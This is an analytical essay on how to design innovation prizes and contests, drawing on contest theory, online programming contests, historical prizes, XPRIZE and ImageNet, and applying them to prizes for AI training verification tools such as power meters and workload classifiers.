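In all the models so far, everyone knows that the problem has a solution. In *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015), the invention may be impossible, and teams become more pessimistic each time an attempt fails. The sponsor chooses how to divide the prize and how much to reveal about who has succeeded.

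Suppose two teams want to know whether a power meter can detect well-disguised training, and both think there is a 50% chance that it can. The contest has two rounds and a $1 million prize. Each round of work costs a team $90,000. If detection is possible, a team that works has a 60% chance of finding the method in that round; otherwise it has no chance.

Suppose the organiser announces any success at once and gives the whole prize to the first team to succeed. Both teams work in the first round. If both fail, each learns that the other failed too, and the probability that detection is possible drops from 50% to about 14%. Even a team with no remaining rival would then expect only about $83,000 from another round, which is less than the round costs, so both teams give up. The overall chance that either team finds the method is 42%.

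Suppose instead that the organiser reveals nothing until the end and divides the money equally among all the teams that have succeeded by then. A team that fails in the first round knows only about its own failure, so it still puts the probability that the method exists at about 29%. Its rival may have succeeded, in which case the method exists and half the prize is still available. Another round is worth about $99,000 on average, so the team carries on. The chance that somebody finds the method rises to about 49%.

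Hiding the results and sharing the prize are both necessary. If the organiser hid the results but kept a single prize, a team would worry that its rival had already won it. If the organiser announced results but shared the prize, sharing would motivate the second team only after the first had succeeded, when the sponsor no longer needed its work.

Halac and colleagues found that the hidden, shared contest is better if a team would keep working for its equal share even when it knew that every rival had already succeeded. In the example, that share is worth 60% of $500,000, or $300,000, far more than the cost of a round. If even half the prize would not make another round worthwhile, the open contest with a single prize is better, provided that teams are optimistic enough to start work. For problems that take two successes in a row, Halac and colleagues describe a version in which only one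 team goes on to the second stage.

This may apply only partly to verification. Halac and colleagues assume that a second success is worthless to the sponsor, but a second verification method that works differently would be valuable because the sponsor could combine the two. This strengthens the case for sharing the prize. Secrecy is harder to defend, because failure in the model is only bad news, whereas a failed meter design can show other engineers what to try next. A field with so few people may lose more by hiding such lessons than it gains by keeping teams optimistic.

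### Where the models fail for verification

All these economists assume that somebody can eventually see how good an entry is. The sponsor in Taylor's model can recognise quality, even though it can't prove it to a court. Terwiesch and Xu describe performance with a single number and say that a contest requires a clear description of the problem. They exclude complex problems with ill-defined interfaces, because coordinating the work would cost too much. These conditions would exclude IFP's mock agreement allowing only training that makes a model better aligned. They would probably also exclude fitting meters, network taps and recomputation together in one data centre, at least until engineers agree on how the parts should connect.

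A sponsor can measure how fast a prover runs, but it can only test a meter's security by asking people to try to fool it. The best entry may then be one that nobody has broken yet, and how strongly this suggests that the design is sound depends on how likely the attackers were to find a flaw. Suppose half of all designs are sound. If attackers would find a flaw in an unsound design 30% of the time, a design that survives has a 59% chance of being sound. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance is 91%.

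Having more entrants can now make the result worse. Suppose every design has a flaw, and the attackers have an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one design survives is 19% with two designs and about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) with ten. In the earlier example with visible scores, the sponsor benefited from a lucky draw because a high score meant a good result. Here, a design that survives by luck is still flawed, and the sponsor may give it the prize. The risk grows further if the same attackers have to divide their time among more designs.

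Halac and colleagues' model also treats a success as final, but someone may break a meter a month after it wins. The sponsor could hold back part of the prize until the design has survived further attacks, but would still depend on people reporting the flaws they find. Che and Gale assume that contestants can't profit from an invention outside the contest. But a government that discovers how to fool a rival's meter can gain a great deal from it, and would do best to keep the flaw secret and let the meter win.

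## Experiments and data from online contest platforms

Some websites run contests all year, which lets economists test parts of this theory. On TopCoder, programmers compete to solve software problems, and on Kaggle, entrants try to make the best predictions from a dataset. Both platforms score entries automatically and keep the results, so researchers can compare many similar contests or change the rules for a randomly chosen group.

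### An open contest against expert-built tools

Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, compared a contest with two programs that experts had already built, MegaBLAST and idAb. The task was to identify which gene segments had joined to form each of 100,000 antibody genes. MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and one of the paper's authors had written idAb specifically for this task.

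The organisers first restated the problem without the biology. They described each gene as a string of letters made from three shorter strings, with some letters added, deleted or changed, and asked for a program that would recover the original three. They published a scoring rule that combined accuracy with speed. They prepared three sets of test data, one for practice, one for scoring entries during the contest and one held out for the final ranking.

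The contest ran on TopCoder for two weeks and offered $6,000 in prizes. Of the 733 people who signed up, 122 submitted code, for a total of 654 submissions, and none of those 122 was a computational biologist.

MegaBLAST identified 72% of the segments correctly and idAb 77%. Thirty entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, and 16 were more accurate than idAb. Eight reached 80%, close to the maximum the data allowed. The entries improved speed much more than accuracy. On a million genes, MegaBLAST took more than four hours and idAb took 47 minutes. The entries that were at least as accurate as these tools took 89 seconds on average, and the three fastest took 16 seconds.

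The work was very cheap for the sponsor. Entrants reported about 2,684 hours, so the sponsor paid roughly $2.24 an hour in prize money, excluding the cost of preparing the problem and the test data.

The comparison doesn't show that a contest beats in-house research with the same resources, because nobody gave the biologists two more weeks, the same scoring rule and $6,000. Some entrants also used standard programming techniques that neither existing tool used, such as processing 16 characters at once, and a hired programmer might have thought of them too. Two of the paper's authors worked for TopCoder.

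*Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three more contests whose entries improved on established algorithms, including one on grouping similar antibodies. But the paper presents them as highlights, so they can't show how often such contests fail.

A contest can also produce an entry that outperforms the sponsor's own work but that the sponsor doesn't use. Culliton, Tu and colleagues, in *Industry competitions*, discuss the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting how users would rate films. A team beat the company's own algorithm within six days. The winning entry combined more than 100 models, and Netflix never fully put it into production. Culliton and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which measured only prediction error. The antibody contest avoided this problem by also scoring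 speed. A prize for workload classification should probably score how much computing a classifier needs, since the classifier may have to run on a small device beside a power meter.

### Adding rivals

Theory predicts that each added rival makes everyone try less hard but gives the sponsor another chance of an excellent entry. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects in TopCoder's regular contests from 2001 to 2007. TopCoder split the hundreds of entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes, and ranked people within their own room. Room sizes varied, partly because some people who had signed up didn't appear, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 observations, each of one room on one problem,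 and adjusted for the skill of the people in the room.

Almost all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people. Each added rival lowered the average score, which was 283, by about 4.6 points, so five more rivals would lower it by about 8%. The best score in the room fell by an estimated 0.9 points per added rival, which could easily be due to chance.

The effect depended on the problem. About half the problems each belonged to a single category with a well-known method. One asked how many playing cards someone would have to stack to reach a given distance over the edge of a table, and 82% of the answers were correct. Other problems combined several categories, so it was less clear how to approach them. One asked for the probability of scoring in a three-on-three basketball game, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

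| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one category | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems that combine categories | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should encourage free entry only for highly uncertain problems. The evidence that extra rivals do harm on routine problems is fairly strong, but the evidence that they help on uncertain ones is weaker. If the estimates for the two kinds of problem are roughly independent, the published standard errors imply that the 2.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the true effect could be zero.

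The study also can't show how the size of a prize matters. Only about a third of these contests paid cash, and the average score fell with added rivals in much the same way in the contests that didn't. Entrants cared about their public ratings, which some employers looked at when hiring. Comparing 15 rivals with 20 is also little help in deciding whether IFP's grand challenge should have two finalists or four.

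The average also hides a difference between strong and weak contestants. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most did worse when more rivals joined, but the most skilled did better. This helps a sponsor who needs only one excellent entry, since the most skilled people are the most likely to produce it.

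### Sharing code during the contest

The antibody contest also tested whether entrants should see one another's work. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) describe randomly dividing the 733 people into three groups of similar skill. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the second, members could see and copy from one another's submissions immediately. The third group kept code secret for the first week and shared it in the second week. Everyone could see the scores.

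Each group had $2,000 in prizes, with $1,000 paid each week. When code was secret, the top five split the week's money. When code was shared, the top five got half of it, and the other half went to people whose earlier code they credited.

| | Secret until the end | Secret for a week, then shared | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
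| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

With immediate sharing, fewer people entered, and they reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours in the secret group. But the sharing group produced the best program, with less than a third as many submissions as the secret group. Thirty of the 33 entrants in the sharing group read other people's code, looking at 34 submissions each on average. They also settled early on a few promising approaches, while people in the secret group kept trying different ones.

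This changes how to interpret the comparison with the biologists' tools, which pools all three groups. The contest's top score came from people who could copy from one another, so collaboration partly explains the contest's success.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Sharing came with a smaller first prize ($250 a week instead of $500), so either the sharing or the smaller prize could have discouraged people. There was also only one group of each kind. When everyone can copy, one excellent early submission improves the whole group's results, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the group happened to include someone able to write it.

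In its summary of Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, the Innovation Growth Lab suggests sharing work early when an effective solution already exists and waiting until the end when none does. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only a problem that existing tools could solve.

If the advice is right, a prize for faster cryptographic proofs should require entrants to share code from the start, because FlashProve already works and the aim is to speed it up. For detecting disguised training, where nobody knows which approach will work, the results of the group that switched after a week suggest a compromise. That group tried almost as many approaches as the secret group and reached a higher top score. A sponsor could keep early entries secret, publish them all halfway through and pay a prize at each stage.

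### Scores and feedback

A sponsor can also publish scores without publishing code. Entrants can see from a leaderboard how far behind they are, which might motivate them or lead them to quit. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, fitted a model of entrants' decisions to data from real contests and used it to simulate the same contests without a leaderboard. They also ran an experiment with student competitions. On average, the leaderboard improved the results.

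Their 2018 version, based on 55 Kaggle contests, also simulated different prize splits and limits on who could take part. The choice of what information to publish mattered most. The simulations are only as accurate as their model of how entrants behave, so the student experiment is a useful check.

In Halac and colleagues' model, it is sometimes better to hide successes when a problem may be impossible. These results don't settle whether that is right, because a Kaggle contest always has a best prediction, even if it is only slightly better than the rest.

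Feedback can also help when people judge the entries. The economist Daniel Gross studied commercial logo contests, in which the sponsor can rate designs while the contest is running. In *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (2017), he found that ratings led some designers to drop out but improved the later work of those who stayed. His simulations suggested that the sponsor ended up with more good designs overall. In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), he found that some competition pushed designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their old ones, but heavy competition made them stop working. These findings suggest that if the panel for the paper stage of IFP's grand challenge gave its criticisms early and let teams revise, it might get better designs from fewer teams.

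Most contests pay only for the final ranking, even when they track progress throughout. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) used a model and a randomised trial to test prizes that depend on what happens during the contest, such as a bonus for an entrant who takes a clear lead before a certain date. A 2023 version of the paper reports that these prizes can significantly improve the results. This gives some support to paying for progress, but only indirect support to cascading tiers, in which each payment is for solving a different and harder problem.

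Entrants may also form teams. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Teamwork in Contests*, found that forming a team is costly and only some partnerships are productive, but that teamwork improves contest outcomes and people form more teams when competition is stronger. A sponsor should probably welcome this in a prize for the best classifier, but in the grand challenge every merger would remove a potential opponent.

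### One prize or ten

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) compared a single prize with ten smaller ones in a randomized field experiment at a large life sciences company, which Lab Manager's *Competitive Pay May Be Best Way to Encourage Innovation* identifies as Thermo Fisher. According to the paper's slides, the two groups had the same number of participants and the same total prize money, and the ten prizes declined in size from first place to tenth.

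The single prize led to significantly more novel work without reducing average output, and it increased output among people working in teams. NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020) explains that the single prize encouraged people to take more risks. Someone who can win seventh prize with a safe idea has less reason to try an unusual one.

This is evidence against the worry that people will give up if only one can win. But the groups were the same size by design, so the experiment provides little evidence about who would choose to enter under each rule. It also didn't test how a start-up would behave if it had to spend $300,000 on a server before competing. For a small software prize in AI verification, a single winner looks reasonable.

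### When AI agents do the work

All these contests took place before AI agents could do most of the programming for an entry. In the antibody contest, people worked about four hours per submission, and an agent could now make many attempts in that time.

In the lottery contest described earlier, a team's spending depends on the prize and the number of rivals, not on the cost of each try. If AI agents cut the cost of a try by 90%, the same prize would pay for ten times as many tries. But if most entrants used the same few AI models, many of their tries would probably be alike, and the sponsor would gain much less than it would from the same number of varied tries.

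More entries also mean more judging. A computer can measure the speed of ten times as many cryptographic proofs at little extra cost. But if experts had to check a new protocol in each entry for security flaws, judging could cost more than the prize. A sponsor could limit the number of entries or require each one to pass an automatic test first.

Agents also make it easier for a sponsor to do the work in-house instead of running a contest. The antibody contest worked partly because outsiders knew programming techniques that the biologists' tools lacked. An in-house engineer can now ask an agent to suggest and test many of those techniques in an afternoon. A prize would be worthwhile mainly for ideas, data or equipment that the sponsor couldn't get that way. In AI verification, that might mean a new way to disguise a training run, or recordings from a kind of chip that the sponsor doesn't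 own.

### Short tasks and weak opponents

Most of the evidence comes from software that takes between 75 minutes and two weeks to write. Cankaya and colleagues' network tap would take a few months to build, and someone would then have to install it in a data centre. Even a simple hardware mistake can take weeks to fix, so a team can't learn from hundreds of quick attempts as TopCoder entrants do.

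Lakhani and colleagues also knew which segments had gone into each antibody gene, because they had generated the genes by computer. The organisers of a workload classification prize would know the right answers only for the disguises included in their test.

TopCoder's regular contests did have a small adversarial part. As Boudreau and colleagues describe, after the 75 minutes of programming came 15 minutes in which entrants could read the code of others in their room and submit a test that they expected it to fail. If the code failed, the challenger gained 50 points and the author lost all the points for that problem. If the code passed, the challenger lost 25 points. For a challenger with probability *p* of being right, the average gain is:

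50*p* − 25(1 − *p*)

The expected gain from submitting a test is positive when its chance of success, *p*, is above one third, even before counting the benefit of a rival's loss. The penalty for a failed test therefore discouraged wild guesses without requiring near certainty. Every successful test also became part of the automatic tests for all other entrants.

An AI verification prize could copy this cheaply. After submitting their classifiers, entrants could send in disguised training workloads that they expected a rival's classifier to miss. The sponsor would run each workload to confirm that it was training, and add the ones the classifier missed to everyone's test.

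But this would still be a mild form of attack. A TopCoder challenger had 15 minutes to find a mistake in a finished program, and a computer ruled on the challenge. A government hiding a training run could spend years on hiding it and would not have to show anyone what it had done. Boudreau and colleagues also treated the challenges mainly as something that might distort the scores, and checked that their results held without the challenges. They did not measure what share of the faults in the code the challengers found.

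## The historical record of inducement prizes, including XPRIZE

For projects that take months or years rather than weeks, the evidence comes from agricultural shows, exhibition medals and a few large modern prizes, such as those run by the XPRIZE Foundation. Nobody assigned these prizes to problems at random, so their effects are harder to determine.

### A century of farm machinery

The most informative statistical study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), examines the competitions for ploughs, reapers and other farm equipment that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted and how much prize money it would pay. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the society made 1,986 awards.

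The society's judges tested the entries in use. They ran reaping machines on a farm at harvest time and used a specially invented instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. They could also withhold a prize. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that bound cut corn into sheaves, but the judges rejected every entry after a field trial. A year later they gave the medal to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

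Brunt and colleagues measured the effect of the prizes by counting patents for each kind of machine. From 1856 to 1872 the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines in a fixed order, so the timing of a prize did not depend on what inventors were about to discover. If the society had instead chosen fields that were already advancing quickly, patents would have risen there anyway.

| Estimated effect in the rotation years | Competition entries | New patents | New patents later renewed |
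|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the prize money | +12% | +0.8% | No clear effect |
| Adding a gold medal | +144% | +16% | +23% |

The last column counts only patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, which suggests the patents were valuable. The gold medal's effect is hard to separate from that of money, because the society tended to offer both for the same machines. Once the researchers controlled for the money prizes, the medal's effect on patents fell to 12%, and its effects on entries and renewed patents were no longer statistically significant in comparable estimates.

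Over the full century, the effect of prizes on patents was indistinguishable from zero. Brunt and colleagues put more trust in the results from the rotation years, because the timing of prizes was arbitrary and inventors had longer notice. That is reasonable, but those patent results cover ten categories of machinery over 17 years. The results are good evidence that prizes attracted entries, but weaker evidence that they produced inventions.

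A prize might also draw inventors away from other useful work. The 2011 paper found that inventors who appeared repeatedly in the records were not noticeably more likely to switch to a category when it had a prize, and concluded that switching could not explain the rise in patents. The version published in 2012 attributes part of the rise to switching. Some inventors may also have held back a finished idea until its category had a prize, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

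The average cash prize was worth about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. But winners could use the society's approval in their advertising.

*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) found something similar for medals that carried no money. After London's Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851, US patenting in prize-winning technologies rose by 40% relative to other technologies exhibited there. A comparison with technologies that had appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggested that publicity was an important reason. These medals rewarded finished work, so the result shows how recognition can affect a field, but not whether a promised payment can get a particular problem solved.

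Both findings are encouraging for a small verification prize. A company that makes power meters might value a certificate from CAISI more than the cash, but only if buyers trust the test behind it. Publicity could also bring engineers into a field that has few of them.

### How well judges chose

The economic historian B. Zorina Khan doubts that most prizes deserved that trust. *Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015) summarises her research on inventors in Britain and the United States, including about 20,000 entries at nineteenth-century industrial fairs in American cities. Wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals, but she could explain very little else about who won. Judges said they rewarded ingenuity, yet they also gave medals for neatness, low prices or an entrant's success in overcoming hardship. They deliberated in private, and losers could not appeal.

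Among Britain's most important inventors, an elite education doubled the chance of winning a prize, while training in science or technology made no significant difference. *Going for Gold* (Khan, 2021), a study of fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874, found that the awards were unrelated to an invention's commercial success.

The agricultural society may have avoided some of these problems because it could test a reaper on a field of wheat. The paper stage of IFP's grand challenge would be closer to Khan's fairs, since experts would compare designs without running them. Publishing the panel's reasons and letting teams reply would address two of her complaints.

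Khan also re-examined the prizes that advocates cite most often. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a large reward of up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Historians now credit the clockmaker John Harrison with the solution, but nobody officially won the prize. Harrison had to deal with the prize's board while competing with others for the award. By Khan's account, Harrison waited 47 years for compensation, which then came from another source. Over its lifetime the board spent about £53,000 on awards and almost exactly as much on salaries and other expenses.

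CAISI's double role in IFP's plan carries the same risk. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field because many of the people qualified to judge will work for an entrant.

A sponsor that fails to pay a deserving winner also gives entrants less reason to compete for its next prize. The French Academy of Sciences offered money in 1775 for a way to make soda from salt. Nicolas Leblanc found one but never received the prize. If entrants see only a 70% chance that a sponsor will pay a deserving winner, a $1 million prize motivates them about as much as a guaranteed $700,000 would.

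Some of the best inventors may never enter prize competitions. In 1863 a maker of billiard tables offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory. John Wesley Hyatt developed a successful one, but the company never paid him the prize, possibly because he didn't want it. He patented his material and founded several firms, which earned him far more. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan studied several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London and found that inventors of commercially valuable things typically patented them and skipped the prizes.

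In AI verification, inventors who don't compete for a prize will probably keep their methods secret. If the inventors of the best ways to disguise a training run did this, the contest would test meters only against the disguises that others were willing to share.

Khan calls the history of prizes a cautionary tale, but she makes an exception for inventions that society needs but markets neglect, such as tropical vaccines. AI verification is closer to these inventions than to commercial products such as billiard balls.

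### Contests that XPRIZE teams won

The Ansari X Prize did much to revive large prizes in modern times. In 1996 the X Prize Foundation, now called XPRIZE, offered $10 million to the first non-governmental team to launch a reusable crewed spacecraft to an altitude of at least 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) reports that 26 teams from seven countries took part. Scaled Composites, an American aircraft design company, won in 2004 after spending about $30 million, three times the prize money.

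Estimates of total spending differ. Scientific American gives the foundation's figure of a little over $60 million, while Brunt and colleagues put it above $100 million. In the lottery contest described earlier, total spending always stays below the prize. For 26 equal teams and a $10 million prize, it would be:

25/26 × $10 million = about $9.6 million

For the same formula to produce $60–100 million of spending, winning would have to be worth roughly $62–104 million to each team. The teams were therefore competing mostly for things other than the prize money, unless they badly overestimated their chances. Kay mentions reputation, knowledge and future business. The organisers had partly counted on this, since they chose a sum large enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract established aerospace companies.

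The foundation wanted to show that private spaceflight was possible and to create business opportunities, and Kay credits the contest with drawing attention to a market for carrying passengers. But to win the prize, a team only had to demonstrate its craft in two flights, not deliver one that anyone could buy.

XPRIZE also managed the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, which offered $2 million from NASA's prize programme. Teams had to fly a rocket that took off and landed vertically, simulating a flight on the Moon. The challenge had an easier and a harder level, each with a first and a second prize. Nobody won in 2006 or 2007, so the organisers carried the money over and kept the same challenge. Armadillo Aerospace and Masten Space Systems shared the prizes for the easier level in 2008 and for the harder one in 2009. Masten spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million.

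This is a useful precedent for the grand challenge. If every meter failed in the first year, the organiser could keep the unclaimed money and invite the teams back, which would cost much less than starting a new contest.

Kay reports that some experts set a purse at between a quarter and a third of the expected development cost. For a verification device that cost $2 million to develop, the purse would be $500,000 to $667,000, and the winner would have to recover at least $1.3 million elsewhere. A rocket company can hope to do that through launch contracts, but a company that makes treaty monitors needs a treaty, or at least a customer that wants to prepare for one. The rule therefore probably sets the purse too low for verification hardware unless the sponsor also lends equipment or promises later contracts.

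### The car contest, in theory and in practice

The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for clean, production-ready cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. According to Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, three teams won in 2010. In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues compared the contest with what economic theory and policymakers would have predicted. They observed events, interviewed teams and organisers, and surveyed participants during the contest.

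MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize attracted 111 teams with 136 vehicles. Entrants ranged from start-ups and universities to families and high schools. An economist trying to avoid duplicated work would choose far fewer teams, but Fiona Murray, who led a study of the contest, thinks the duplication is acceptable when nobody knows what a solution will look like.

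Many of the car contest's entrants told the researchers that winning was not a significant motive. They wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. These findings conflict with the assumption in the earlier section's models that teams enter to make money.

The models also assume that the organiser can fix the rules at the start. The car contest began with one class of vehicle and one race, but the organisers later split it into two divisions and added two more races. Murray considers such changes almost inevitable. They would cause more trouble in IFP's grand challenge, where a team might build its disguise around one definition of "training" and then find that a new definition had made its conduct legal or exposed it.

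Extra races also cost money. Murray says that policymakers know grants are expensive to administer but tend to assume that prizes cost nothing to run. The agricultural society's trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, and its tractor trials alone cost almost £5,000 in 1920. It eventually held fewer competitions, mainly because of the expense. In a verification contest, the organiser would have to run the clusters, investigate accusations and pay experts to attack the devices, perhaps for several years.

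### Prizes without a winner, or without a clear goal

The Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $30 million for lunar robots, expired unclaimed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the US Congressional Budget Office, had warned in 2004 that a prize for something risky and expensive has to be very large. When a prize expires, no one can tell from that alone whether the purse was too small or the goal too hard. The teams can't recover what they spent, though the sponsor may save money.

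The XPRIZE Foundation cancelled Archon Genomics, a $10 million prize for rapid human genome sequencing. Cancelling a prize can be reasonable if its target no longer makes sense, but it breaks a promise to the teams working towards it. A sponsor could reduce the damage by publishing the conditions for cancellation in advance and setting aside some money for teams that have already passed a test.

The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE had a vague goal, and a panel and an audience judged the entries. They could identify an impressive project, but they could not establish that it had met a target because the prize did not define one.

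XPRIZE awarded its Carbon Removal prize in 2025. Removing carbon dioxide from the air benefits everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. After the award, a winning company can build more machines only if a government or another buyer funds the removal.

### A test, a buyer and a moving target

Most of these contests had a workable test, but they differed widely in whether anyone wanted the result and whether the target stayed relevant. The table also includes the Netflix Prize.

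| Contest | How organisers tested entries | Who might buy or use the result | Whether the field overtook the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheaf-binding medal, 1877–78 | Field trial | Farmers | Partly: McCormick already had a binding machine in 1876 |
| Ansari X Prize | Two flights to 100 km within two weeks | Possible space passengers | No: teams needed eight years to reach it |
| Lunar Lander Challenge | Simulated lunar flights | Possibly NASA and its contractors | No: nobody met it until the third year |
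| Progressive Automotive | Fuel economy, races and readiness for production | Car buyers, who placed little value on extreme efficiency | No sign of it, but the organisers changed the format |
| Netflix Prize | Prediction error | Netflix itself | Partly: its market changed, so the findings mattered less |

A clear test lets a sponsor finish a contest and pay the right team, but the car contest shows why that may not be enough. Murray pointed out that customers did not much value a super-efficient car and that carbon emissions mostly had no price. The market was not going to reward the invention, which was a good reason to offer a prize. But the prize did not change the market, and the winners still had to find customers.

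Without a promise from someone to buy or install the product, a prize might produce a good prototype but no factory to make it. *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil, 2006) discusses one such promise, the advance market commitment, in which a government agrees to buy a certain quantity of a product if it meets a stated standard. For AI verification, a government could promise to buy 50 power meters that survive a specified series of attacks, or AI companies could agree in advance to install them. Installing the first few in working data centres would also reveal practical problems that a contest might miss.

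A prize schedule fixed in advance can also fall behind a changing field. The agricultural society's fixed rotation gave inventors time to prepare, but in 1868 its own journal carried a complaint that the society might have to wait two years to announce an improvement because it was the wrong year for that machine. By the 1870s the society thought progress in some categories had levelled off, partly because of the rotation, and it went back to choosing targets directly.

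AI verification may need even more flexible targets. FlashProve can already prove a 1,024-token request in seconds, so a prize for producing such a proof in under a minute would reward work that Anthropic has already done. The sponsor could instead ask entrants to beat the best published method on the closing date by a fixed margin. For physical devices, which take longer to develop, the sponsor could keep the task the same but update the chips and disguises in the final test, and tell teams this from the start.

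### What would have happened anyway

FlashProve also shows how easily a prize can get credit for something it didn't cause. Suppose a sponsor had offered a prize for one-minute proofs shortly before Anthropic released its system. Anthropic might have won, and the prize would have seemed to work, even though the company developed FlashProve without one. Williams (2012), in *Innovation Inducement Prizes*, explains that measuring what a prize achieved requires estimating what would have happened without it, and calls this the fundamental evaluation problem. She describes the amount of available evidence as very small.

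Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered money for a solution to the longitude problem and given up before Britain tried. Khan argues that somebody might have solved it without Parliament's prize, because a solution would have been so profitable.

The problem gets worse if people mainly study the successes. Kay's three main cases (the Ansari prize, the lunar lander contest and DARPA's races for driverless vehicles) were already known as successes when he chose them. People can learn from them how to run a prize, but not how often prizes work.

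A hypothetical example shows the combined effect of these two problems. Suppose sponsors offer 100 prizes of $10 million each. Thirty are won, but 20 of the winning solutions would have been found by the same date without a prize. A book about the 30 winners would make prizes look very reliable, but the sponsors would have paid $300 million for ten additional solutions, or $30 million each, before counting the cost of running all 100 contests. That could still be a bargain if each additional solution were worth $100 million.

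Advocates such as Kalil and IFP argue that a government offering a prize need not pick a team in advance and pays only for success. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) draws on a detailed study of the car contest to examine how prizes work and the problems of governing them. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers an unvetted guess that large prizes attract private money worth two to ten times their purse. The Ansari estimates fall roughly within that range.

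Critics see much of that private money as a cost that the sponsor has passed to others. If the Ansari teams together spent between $60 million and $100 million, 50% to 70% of it came from teams that won nothing. Some of those teams may have learned useful things or enjoyed the work, but the research can still be expensive for society when the sponsor pays little. In AI verification, a failed project could occupy a noticeable share of the field's engineers for a year, so their time may matter more than the money.

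The evidence has not settled this disagreement. The Rethink Priorities review found little quantitative evidence about how prizes affect innovation. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that runs prizes and so has an interest in their success, still describes the evidence on their causal impact as emerging. It notes that prizes are hard to compare because sponsors tailor each one to its problem.

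A verification sponsor could produce some better evidence by copying the agricultural society's rotation. It could choose several problems that are ready for a prize, such as workload classification, faster proofs and tamper-resistant meters, and draw lots to decide which gets a prize first. Researchers could then compare progress on that problem with progress on those that don't have a prize yet. With so few problems, they could detect only a large effect. The sponsor should keep the dates of later prizes secret so that teams have less reason to hold back results for them.

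## Contests decided by a measured score: ImageNet, ARC Prize and ZPrize

A computer can score some contests without judges. This avoids the private panel deliberations that Khan complained about, but the result then depends entirely on the test data and the scoring formula. Three such contests, in image recognition, abstract reasoning and cryptography, are closer to AI verification than contests for ploughs or rockets are.

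### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. From 2010 to 2017, the organisers ran a yearly contest using part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes the rules. In the main task, a program had to name the object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories.

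Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on. They also received about 100,000 test photographs without the labels, and sent their program's answers to a server that computed the score. Many photographs show several objects, so a program could give five answers, and the server counted an error only if none of them was right. These are the winners' error rates, for entries that used only the supplied training photographs:

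| 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. They entered a neural network with 60 million parameters, trained for less than a week on two consumer graphics cards. The runner-up, which used image features designed by hand, had an error rate of 26.2%, ten points higher. Many researchers had thought neural networks were a dead end for this kind of problem, but the result was hard to dismiss because all the entrants had used the same photographs. Within two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

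The ImageNet contest offered no large cash prize, so money had little to do with the result. The winners' reward came a few months later, when Google bought the company the three of them had founded, much as a Victorian manufacturer could sell more reapers after winning a medal. The dataset was probably at least as important as the contest, because a network as large as the winners' needs a great many examples and no earlier collection of labelled photographs had been nearly as large. AI verification has no similar dataset, so a sponsor might achieve more by publishing a large labelled collection of power recordings than by doubling the prize money.

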